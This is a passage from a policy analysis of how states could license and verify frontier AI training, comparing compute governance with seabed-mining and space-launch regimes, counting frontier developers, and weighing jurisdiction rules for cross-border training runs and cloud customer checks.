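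A regulator must also be able to show its evidence. After NORI's parent company sought to mine under American law instead of the Authority's, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether NORI and a sister company were breaking their contracts. The parent was pursuing its plan openly, so the Authority hardly needed inspectors to learn of it. In July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber ordered the Authority to give the companies information they had requested about the inquiry, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). A supervisor would find it awkward to obey such an order if its suspicions rested on satellite images or secret intelligence.

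### Buildings and power

The equipment for a large training run is easier to find than a ten-centimetre satellite. In November 2025, the research organization Epoch AI opened a public database of the largest AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a big site needs rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can estimate the site's power from the number and size of these units, and use permits for generators and turbines to help check the estimate. Successive images show when each building went up, which gives a foreign government many months' warning that a developer will have new capacity.

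To see how far such evidence goes, suppose that a developer plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the nominal peak of Nvidia's H100, and needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. What follows is arithmetic on these assumptions.

- All the chips together do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.
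- The run takes 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days.
- The site draws about 150 megawatts throughout.

The power figure of 1.5 kilowatts a chip is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, which works out to the same figure.

A developer could not hide a 150-megawatt site from a government that was looking for it, but the buildings would look the same from above whatever the chips were computing. During those 145 days, the same chips could answer customers' questions, run thousands of small experiments, or train fifty models at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each. The site would pass the superintelligence draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours.

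Electricity use is weak evidence of whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that tens of thousands of chips in a training run may pause and resume together, which makes a data centre's power demand jump by tens of megawatts. Demand from serving customers is usually smoother and follows the time of day. But grid companies dislike such jumps, so operators have ordinary engineering reasons to smooth them out, and steady demand does little to rule out training.

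Public evidence also leaves out many sites. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset of about 500 systems covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A home state could do much better than outside researchers because it can require operators to declare their sites and compare the declarations with electricity bills. Another country would have to rely on images and leaks unless a treaty gave it more information.

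### Chip sales and cloud records

Very few companies design or make the most capable chips, so a government with access to their order books can estimate how many exist and who first bought them. Seabed supervision has no close equivalent. But the count becomes less reliable with every resale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. That best guess alone would more than equip the 100,000-chip site in the example, and the wide range shows how uncertain the count is.

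An owner can keep an inventory of its chips by serial number, and an inspector can check a sample of it against the racks. Software can help locate chips between visits, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built an optional tool for customers to do this. An inspector can use an accurate inventory to work out the most computing a developer could do, but not what the developer has used the chips for.

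Cloud companies that rent out chips know who each customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, because they need this information for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries, which would keep records, check who their large customers are and cut off those who break the rules. They would act much like a launch provider that refuses to carry an unlicensed satellite.

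The bill still gives only an upper limit on the computation used. For the example run, it would show 100,000 chips in use for 145 days. At their nominal peak, those chips could perform about 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in that time, two and a half times what the run used (arithmetic). To tell whether the customer was training a model, the provider would have to examine patterns in network traffic and chip activity, and customers pay providers partly to keep out of their work. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside provider has records that a government could request.

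### Inspection inside the data centre

An inspector inside the building can count chips and trace the cables between them, and a dense network among many thousands of chips suggests large-scale training. To find out what the chips are computing, the inspector needs the developer's logs. Seabed inspectors in Mexico were similarly limited, since they could climb into the tanks but had to rely on NORI for the vehicle's track. For a site abroad, there is also the prior question of which state may enter.

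Computing is easier to inspect than mining in one respect, because an inspector can repeat part of a computation but not an event like the *Hidden Gem*'s eight-hour spill. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to repeat part of a training run. During training, the chips occasionally save a record of the model's parameters, and the developer keeps a transcript of the data and settings it used. Inspectors later pick a segment at random, run it again from one saved record, and check whether they arrive at the next. If they do, the developer did that calculation. A false transcript would have to pass checks at points the developer could not predict.

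To use this method, inspectors need access to the model and the data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, or a secure facility that both sides trust to do the comparison. They also need assurance that the developer has declared all its chips, because even a perfect transcript of one training run provides no evidence about other runs.

Several recent studies have tried to combine such methods into a verification system that rival states could accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The layers overlap so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat undetected. The study concludes that states could eventually verify rules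 on large-scale AI development, but that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a serious attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about trust between states and still finds that some agreements on large data centres could be verified after substantial preparation.

Laboratory work supports part of this programme. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared a language model's outputs with those of a trusted copy, allowing for small random differences between machines. Within 300 output tokens, a few paragraphs of text, the method detected almost perfectly when the operator had swapped in a cruder, compressed version of the model. A state could use such checks to confirm that chips declared as serving customers were doing so. The experiment did not test the method against a state determined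 to mislead the checker.

That last condition matters most for features inside the chips, which can already produce a signed statement of what software is running. However, TEE.fail, a 2025 academic paper, showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat this type of protection in widely used processors and forge such statements. Cloud customers may accept the weakness because they trust the data centre's owner, but under a treaty the owner is the party being inspected.

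On this evidence the methods differ a good deal in readiness.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | How much equipment a declared site holds | Usable now |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Whether the records leave something out | Usable now where the law protects staff |
| Monitoring devices on cables and power lines | Whether the activity fits the declared work | Parts exist, but no complete system has faced a hostile state |
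| Re-running samples | Whether the declared calculation took place | Research demonstrations |
| Security features in chips | Which software ran on a chip | On sale, but weak against an owner with physical access |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of outside scrutiny of developers, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up against deliberate deception. It treats the lower levels as near-term goals. A licensing state supervising a mostly cooperative company could therefore begin with ordinary audits. Rival governments that expect each other to cheat would want the highest level, which nobody can provide yet.

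### Why one large run makes a poor trigger

Laws already use training compute to identify powerful models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and a California law of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can roughly check it against the chips used and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do.

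Training compute has become a less reliable filter as developers have changed how they build models. Much of the recent improvement comes from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, which can be cheap. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training behind its R1 model cost $294,000, about 5 per cent of the roughly $5.6 million it gave for the base model. Post-training can also be very large, and xAI said in 2025 that it had trained Grok 4's reasoning at the scale of a main run. Epoch AI estimated the same year that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, so a limit set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected that reversal to be temporary, but a licensing rule would still have to work while it lasted.

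California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original compute total. This formally closes the gap but makes the total much harder to observe. A regulator would have to track every modification of every copy, including small jobs that can't be detected from outside the building, and would depend on the developer to report which jobs belonged to which model.

A limit on training may not cover a developer's internal use of its finished model to write software or do research, since this may involve no training. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can also improve performance by letting a model compute for longer on each problem. This extra computation happens during use, so a rule based on training FLOP does not count it. An outside observer cannot distinguish chips running an internal project from chips serving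 paying customers.

Developers can also divide a run between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023 for engineering reasons. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a ten-gigawatt run, using more than sixty times the power of the 150-megawatt example, would be technically feasible over sites spread across thousands of kilometres. If ten sites shared the 150-megawatt run equally, each would draw 15 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A limit on each site would then not cover the run, while a limit on the developer's total would, but an inspector at any one site could not confirm that total.

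Better training methods also make any fixed compute limit less effective over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need about an eighth as much in two years. A treaty body could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would extend it to smaller and less visible equipment. At the speeds in the example, 16 chips, the number at which the superintelligence draft begins to regulate, would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They would draw roughly 24 kilowatts, too little to stand out in any satellite image or electricity record.

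A licence tied only to the training run would therefore rely on a part of AI development that is becoming less informative. If a state instead licensed the developer and required it to declare all its sites and chips and account for how it uses them, supervision would start from facts that the state can partly check.

### Where the difference is greatest

Training runs are harder to supervise than launches or mining, but the difference is one of degree and depends on the stage of the work. The preparations are relatively easy to observe, because a frontier developer needs a large site that takes many months to build and is visible in permits and from orbit, whereas Swarm's satellites fitted in the hand. While a large run is under way, an AI inspector without good records would be about as dependent on the operator as the Authority was on NORI, though the inspector might be able to check the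 records by repeating the work.

AI development differs most from space and seabed activity in what a state can observe after the main training run ends. Other countries can keep measuring a satellite's position after launch, and a later expedition can survey the tracks a mining vehicle leaves in the sediment. But a developer can improve a trained model, copy it and use it inside the company on chips that were already running, without new construction or any change that a satellite or meter would reliably detect. A state that supervised only the training run would lose sight of the model just as it became capable of causing harm. It would then depend on records, inspectors with access to the company's systems, and staff willing to talk.

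## How many frontier developers there are, and in which states

If states licensed developers rather than individual training runs, they would currently supervise about nine companies, five American and four Chinese. The figure depends on what counts as the frontier and excludes anything a company or government has kept secret.

### Nine companies in two countries

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and records the developer's country. The count of nine comes mainly from its May 2026 figures. Epoch AI lists Google's models under the United States, although Google DeepMind, which builds them, has its headquarters in London.

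Another way to count developers is by who has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The running list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

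| Developer | Home state | Model and release date | ECI score | Signed the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159 | Yes |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 157 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 156 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 155 | No |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 152 | No |
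| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (April 2026) | 150 | No |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 150 | No |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147 | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146 | No |

The models shown for xAI and DeepSeek are older than the rest, so they probably understate those companies' current capabilities. Most of the code's other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier, but they include Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada, the most likely candidates to add another home state.

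A treaty would need a firmer cut-off than this. A cut-off five points below GPT-5.5 Pro would include the Google, Anthropic and Meta models but none of the four Chinese models in the table, while a cut-off ten points below would include three of the four. The scores are too uncertain to determine where the cut-off should be, because Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) and Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlap.

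Counting by training compute gives a different list. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4 and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, below the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. It puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and Grok 4 at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, though it calls both estimates speculative. A treaty that used the AI Act's threshold could therefore regulate mostly American companies, which would give the United States a reason to refuse it.

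### Clusters, chips and cloud capacity

AI computing hardware is about as concentrated as the developers. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known AI cluster performance, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had about a tenth. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

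These shares are more than a year old, and the dataset they come from leaves out most of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also warns that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many of the systems remotely. Dror Poleg has instead charted training compute by the developer's country, using data up to August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

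Even fewer companies supply the chips used to train advanced models. An essay on The Living Library puts Nvidia's share of these chips at 80 to 90 per cent, and says there are a handful of large cloud providers, including Microsoft and Amazon. China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

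None of these counts would reveal a secret project. Epoch AI can score only models that someone has tested or described, and a developer may use a stronger one internally for months before announcing it. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* reports that in May 2025 the largest known government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. But a government could also train a model on clusters it rents or requisitions from private owners. The count of nine is therefore a minimum, and any projects it misses are likely to be those that governments would most want to protect with a national security exception.

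### Seabed contractors and launch companies

At the end of January 2026, 31 seabed exploration contracts were in force. The annex to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 21 different contractors, backed by 20 states. *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (Abdul Malik, 2026) gives a consistent count of 22 contractors, one of which has given up its rights. Governments hold nine of the contracts themselves, so those nine have no private operator to supervise.

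Rocket launches are more concentrated. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* lists 325 launches by 25 providers. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2026) uses a slightly wider count and lists 329 attempts, 170 of them by SpaceX.

| | Frontier AI | Seabed exploration | Orbital launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 9 developers | 21 contractors | 25 providers |
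| Countries | 2 | 20 | 10, plus Europe for Arianespace |
| United States | 5 developers | No contracts | 193 of 325 launches |
| China | 4 developers | 5 of 31 contracts | 93 of 325 launches |

By these numbers, AI resembles space much more than the seabed. American and Chinese providers made 88 per cent of the launches in 2025, and the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* reports that American organizations operated 76 per cent of active satellites at the end of that year. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty applies to this activity despite the concentration, because both countries are parties to the treaty.

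### A few licences and two possible refusals

Supervising so few developers could be cheap. The International Seabed Authority (2026) has 57 staff posts and a budget of $26.4 million for 2025 and 2026 together, or about $430,000 a year for each contract. That budget also pays for meetings and for drafting the rules on extraction. The same budget spread over nine AI developers would provide almost $1.5 million a year for each.

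That would not be enough to keep specialists inside each company all year. Ten times as much, about $130 million a year in total, might be enough. This is about 4 per cent of what the chips for one 100,000-chip site would cost at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100. Cost is therefore a weak argument against licensing developers, at least while there are nine of them.

The same concentration gives the US and Chinese governments great power over the treaty. If the United States stayed out, the treaty would not cover five of the nine developers and about three-quarters of the known cluster performance. China's absence would remove the other four developers and 15 per cent of the performance. Either government could in practice keep both countries out, because each would find it hard to restrain its own companies while their competitors in the other country remained free.

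Seabed mining shows how a single absent state can undermine a treaty that almost every other state has joined. The Convention on the Law of the Sea has 172 parties, but the United States never ratified it and passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. American regulators issued four exploration licences in 1984, but companies later gave up two of them and nobody mined commercially, so the US absence mattered little for decades.

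That changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered his government to speed up deep-sea mining. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that at least seven companies had since filed about a dozen applications with the US ocean agency. In the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, the areas companies have sought or obtained from the United States are about half the size of those already designated under the international system, and some of the claims overlap with the Authority's own contracts. The United States regards mining there as a freedom of the high seas, while the Authority and the European Commission dispute the legal basis. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency had still not decided on The Metals Company's applications.

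The United States' refusal to join the seabed treaty became a serious problem only when companies wanted to mine and their government encouraged them. In AI, companies already want to build frontier systems and the US government already encourages them, so a treaty without the United States would not have decades to establish itself before facing the same problem.

The other members would have more leverage over China than over the United States. If the United States joined and China did not, members could withhold Nvidia's chips, which Huawei is far from able to replace. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly essay, describes states already forming "techno-blocs" that share control of such inputs and exclude outsiders. If the United States refused to join, the countries that make Nvidia's chips and the machines used to produce them would have to threaten their most powerful ally. The EU could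 still regulate what American companies sell in Europe, but most training in the United States would remain unsupervised.

### Companies whose influence rivals that of states

Even if both governments joined, they would have to make their largest companies obey. According to the abstract of *Silicon Sovereigns* on the blog International Law Reporter, Chesterman (2025) thinks the debate pays too much attention to rivalry between countries and too little to the growing imbalance between public governance and private control. He argues that power is passing to a few technology firms "whose influence now rivals that of states", and that a "digital oligarchy" may be replacing international institutions. If so, a treaty that reaches companies through governments relies on governments that are weaker than the companies.

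Private industry owned about 40 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset in 2019 and 80 per cent by 2025. A government that wanted to check a large training run by repeating part of it might therefore have to use chips owned by the industry it was checking.

The essay on The Living Library compares today's technology firms to the East India Company, which by the mid-18th century had its own army, territories and foreign policy. An AI developer has none of these, and its data centres stand on a state's territory. Chatham House similarly argues that the usual account of corporate power misses ways in which governments still shape what technology companies can do. SpaceX dominates its industry more than any one developer dominates AI, and it still needs the FAA's permission to launch. This shows that a company of that size can be subject to licensing, though it doesn't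 prove that the FAA could refuse SpaceX anything important for long.

Chesterman's argument is stronger as a warning that governments may not want to use their power. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, reject the idea that states and AI companies are simply adversaries, since each can add to the other's power as well as erode it. A government that sees a developer as a national asset may choose to supervise it lightly even if it is able to do more. The concern also applies mainly to the United States. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's work on the geopolitics of AI.

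### How long the frontier will stay this small

Some developers publish the file containing a model's parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download the model and run it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

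The gap may be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. Even that is shorter than the fourteen months the Authority took to clear NORI's seabed mining test.

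However, the lag measures how quickly people can get hold of a capability, and is weak evidence of how many companies can train a new one. Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, are already among the nine. China's participation therefore matters more than its 15 per cent of cluster performance suggests, because Chinese companies could release models worldwide that other members had agreed to restrict.

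Reaching a given level of capability takes less and less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, yet it scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index against GPT-4's 126. But costs at the frontier are rising. Hardware costs and power needs for leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, and if that trend continues, the largest system in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

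Suppose a training run fully occupies today's largest cluster. If the compute needed for the same result keeps halving every eight months, and the largest cluster keeps growing 2.5 times a year, then in two years the run would need only a fiftieth of the largest cluster for the same length of time. Many more companies, in more countries, could afford that. Licensed developers could remain few for years under a treaty that covered only the most capable models of the day, but more companies and home states would have to be added each year if it covered every model above a fixed level of danger.

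## Which state would license a training run that crosses borders

A count of nine developers in two countries assigns each company to one state, but a single training run can involve several states. Suppose a developer incorporated and headquartered in the United States trains a model in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on chips that an Emirati firm owns. The developer rents the chips through a cloud company managed from Ireland, stores the finished model's parameters (its weights) in Norway, and sells access worldwide. A treaty that copied Article VI would require authorization from "the appropriate State Party", and each of these governments could argue that the phrase meant one of the others.

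### Four ways to choose a state

Under a rule based on nationality, the United States would license the run. American officials could question the developer's staff and demand its plans, test results and training logs, including records it keeps on servers abroad. They could also order it to stop, and the order would work without anyone entering the data centre because the developer's engineers run the training remotely. But they could not inspect the chips without Emirati consent, so they would have trouble confirming that the developer had reported everything it ran on them.

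A company's nationality is less clear when it is headquartered in one country and registered in another. Alibaba's parent company is run from Hangzhou but incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. If incorporation alone determined nationality, Britain would be responsible for the parent of a Chinese developer.

A territorial rule would make the UAE the licensing state, at least while the training lasts. Emirati officials could enter the building, count the chips and cut off the electricity, but they would need the developer's records to tell what the chips were computing. Their power over the model would end once the developer had moved the weights to Norway.

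Having the model file on its territory gives Norway little control over the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The developer could send it to another country in about half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection. Norway could seize the server on its territory, but not copies held in other countries.

A rule based on control could select any of three states, depending on what must be controlled. The American developer decides what to train, the Emirati firm controls the hardware, and the Irish cloud company controls access to it. Ireland could order the cloud company to hand over its billing records, or to stop the run by suspending the developer's account. If the cloud company had an American parent, the United States could give the same orders. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell cloud services in Europe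 through Irish subsidiaries. For licensing, the most useful version of the rule would select the state of the company that makes the decisions about the run, since only that company can change how it trains the model. In this case, that state is again the United States.

A market rule would give licensing authority to every state where the model is offered, which could be nearly every country. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and order the company to withdraw it from the European market, wherever the training took place. These powers over a finished product are considerable, but like a licence for release, they come too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use. Almost two hundred governments also could not each decide whether the same run may begin.

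### Everyone who took part in the launch

Space law makes every state involved in a launch liable rather than choosing one. Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), states that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable, so a state that suffers damage can claim the full amount from any of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others. A state that only provided the launch site counts as a participant in the joint launch.

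Applied to AI, the same definition would cover a state that trains a model or procures its training, and a state whose territory or facility is used for the training. The UAE clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the United States does, because the convention refers to a state that procures a launch, and lawyers disagree about whether a private company's order counts as its government's. An AI treaty would need to specify that such an order counts. Ireland's status would also be arguable, since managing access to a data centre might not amount to providing a facility.

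Norway would escape liability, because the developer brings the weights there only after training. Similarly, a state does not become a launching state when its company buys a satellite already in orbit. But if thieves stole the weights from the Norwegian server, Norway would have been in the best position to prevent the theft. A definition based only on the launch works better for satellites, whose launch fixes much of what can happen later, than for model weights, which can be stolen at any time.

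Joint liability would give the UAE a strong reason to find out what its tenants were training. It might also make smaller countries reluctant to host large sites, since they could owe all the damages for a model they had no means of judging. It also leaves open which state should supervise the developer, so the United States and the UAE could each assume that the other was doing it.

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states that launch a space object together must agree on which of them will register it and so have jurisdiction over it. This procedure is more useful for licensing AI than the liability rule, because it gives one government the power to act while the others keep a share of the responsibility.

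### Two sponsors on the seabed

Under the seabed regime, a company may need sponsorship from both its state of nationality and the state that effectively controls it. In its 2011 opinion, the ITLOS Chamber noted that the Authority's regulations require the controlling state to certify that the applicant is financially sound. It also held that multiple sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the Authority's rules provide otherwise.

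Under the seabed rule, the United States would be the only sponsor in the test case, because the developer is American and Americans control it. The UAE would have no role, even though the training takes place there. The rule ignores territory because no state has sovereignty over the Area.

The result changes if the developer sets up an Emirati subsidiary to rent the chips and train the model, even if the engineers and code stay the same. The following table assumes that an AI treaty would count a company's order as an order by its state.

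| Rule | American company trains the model itself | Its Emirati subsidiary trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | UAE |
| Location of the chips | UAE | UAE |
| Launching state | United States and UAE | UAE, and United States if the parent ordered the run |
| Dual sponsorship, control shown by registration | United States | UAE |
| Dual sponsorship, control judged by ownership and direction | United States | UAE and United States |

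Under two of the five rules, paperwork alone would remove the United States from the list. Whether the seabed rule is one of them depends on what "effective control" means, a term the Convention does not define.

### Registration or economic control

*Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* (2024), an article in the Marine Pollution Bulletin, describes two readings of "effective control". Under the first, regulatory control, a state controls a company that is subject to its laws. The International Seabed Authority has so far followed this reading and accepted registration in the sponsoring state as sufficient. Under the second, economic control, what matters is who owns and directs the company. The article argues for requiring both, so that contractors are properly accountable and developing states take a meaningful part in the industry.

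It makes a large practical difference whether ownership determines which states must sponsor a contractor. *Submission on Effective Control* (Currie 2023), a paper for the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, pointed to contractors that Nauru and Tonga sponsored but The Metals Company, incorporated in Canada, owned. A third contractor, UK Seabed Resources, was registered in Britain and belonged at the time to a Norwegian company. Currie asked why Norway was not a sponsor if Norwegians controlled the contractor. When the coalition raised the takeover of the Tongan contractor, the Authority's Secretary-General replied in 2021 that there were no further regulatory issues to consider, because Tonga remained the sponsor and did not object.

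The coalition opposes all deep-sea mining and has an interest in a test that some contractors would fail, but its reading fits the Convention's wording better. One argument for it appears in working group slides published by the International Seabed Authority (2025). The Convention refers to companies "effectively controlled" by a state *or its nationals*. Private citizens have no regulatory powers, so control by them can't mean regulatory control. The registration reading also leaves the second sponsor with little purpose, since any company registered in its sponsoring state would automatically pass the test.

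Registration has the advantage that anyone can look it up. DeepGreen, the predecessor of The Metals Company, told American securities regulators that it regarded incorporation, registration and the grant of nationality as critical factors, regardless of who owned the subsidiary. It said that neither its sponsors nor the Authority had challenged this. Ownership is harder to establish. *The emerging political economy of deep-sea mining* (2025), a study of ownership in the industry, argues that corporate structures are so opaque and easily changed that they weaken international regulation and shift risk onto states and local communities.

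Negotiators were still considering the question in July 2026, when the Netherlands and Canada's *Introductory note to the Standard on Effective Control* (2026) set out the relevant treaty articles and passages of the 2011 opinion. By then, The Metals Company had also provided some evidence, because Nauru's sponsorship of its subsidiary had not prevented the parent company from planning to mine under American law.

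An AI treaty would need a way to identify which company gives the orders, and shareholdings alone may not show this. Rojas and Phillips, in a 2019 paper cited by Currie, suggest looking at who holds most of the shares, capital or votes, or can elect most of the board. These indicators can conflict. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held only about a quarter of the company but had the right to appoint its board. The foundation and the company are both American, so the conflict doesn't affect the choice of state, but it would if a foreign investor held most of the shares.

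An Antarctic minerals convention of 1988, which never came into force, sets a different test. The sponsoring state must be able to ensure that substantial resources of the operator are available for carrying out the convention. An Emirati subsidiary that owned nothing and rented every chip would fail this test even if it were properly registered. Currie doubts that the test is sufficient, because access to a company's assets does not give a state control over its daily work. A state with power over an AI developer's engineers and managers has more control than one with a claim on the developer's money.

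### Campuses abroad, rented chips and data embassies

The test case resembles an existing arrangement. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, more than the 150 megawatts needed for a training run on 100,000 chips.

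The United States also has power over such sites because it controls exports of the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. None of the four links covers this export authority, which extends inside foreign data centres even when the developer renting the chips isn't American. But it is mainly meant to keep the chips from rivals of the United States, and an export licence is not a judgement about whether a model trained on the chips would be safe.

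Renting abroad can also hide the customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, which they used to build a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their employer had rented the servers through a company registered in Malaysia. Under a nationality rule based on registration, Malaysia would have been the licensing state for the Chinese company's model but would have had little reason to know that the model existed.

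American law only partly covers this kind of rental. Export controls apply to shipping a chip abroad, but the government has traditionally not treated using one remotely as an export. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer headquartered in China would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote access in the same way as shipments. These measures are meant to deny computing power to foreign rivals, and would leave an American developer training its own model in the UAE largely unaffected.

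A more radical way to settle which law applies is the data embassy, a data centre that the host state agrees to treat somewhat like a foreign mission. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data embassy in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to commercial computing, so that a foreign country's law could govern data held on Saudi soil.

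If the UAE gave the American developer's site this status, the United States could inspect it as freely as a site in Texas. But the UAE would give up its right to enter, which is the only independent check on what the American government and the developer report. A licensing treaty could instead give the licensing state's inspectors a right of entry without excluding the host state's inspectors.

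### Customer checks by cloud providers

The proposal to use cloud companies as intermediaries suits this case because they deal with both the developer and the owner of the chips. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in 2023 that these companies should have to know their customers, much as banks do. *From Compute to Coercion* connects this idea to the duties of states. A state that must exercise due diligence could meet part of its obligation by regulating cloud companies, with stricter rules where the danger is greater or the provider has more control over the equipment and more influence over the customer. The paper does not claim that the companies themselves owe duties under international law.

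In the test case this would work in four steps.

1. Before renting out the chips, the cloud company establishes who the developer is and who directs it.
2. It checks that the developer has a licence for a run of that size, and refuses the order if not.
3. During the run it records how many chips the developer uses and for how long, and reports the totals to the Irish authorities, which pass them to the licensing state.
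4. If the licensing state withdraws its permission, the cloud company suspends the account.

The first step has to involve checking more than the name on the contract, because in the Malaysian episode a check of the register would have found a genuine local company.

The treaty would also have to specify which company does the checking. Otherwise the Emirati owner of the chips and the Irish-managed company might each assume that the other had done it. It makes most sense to give the duty to the company that can suspend the account, and to bar the owner from renting chips through anyone who has not accepted that duty. In January 2024 the American government proposed narrower customer checks, which would have covered foreign users of American cloud services but not American developers.

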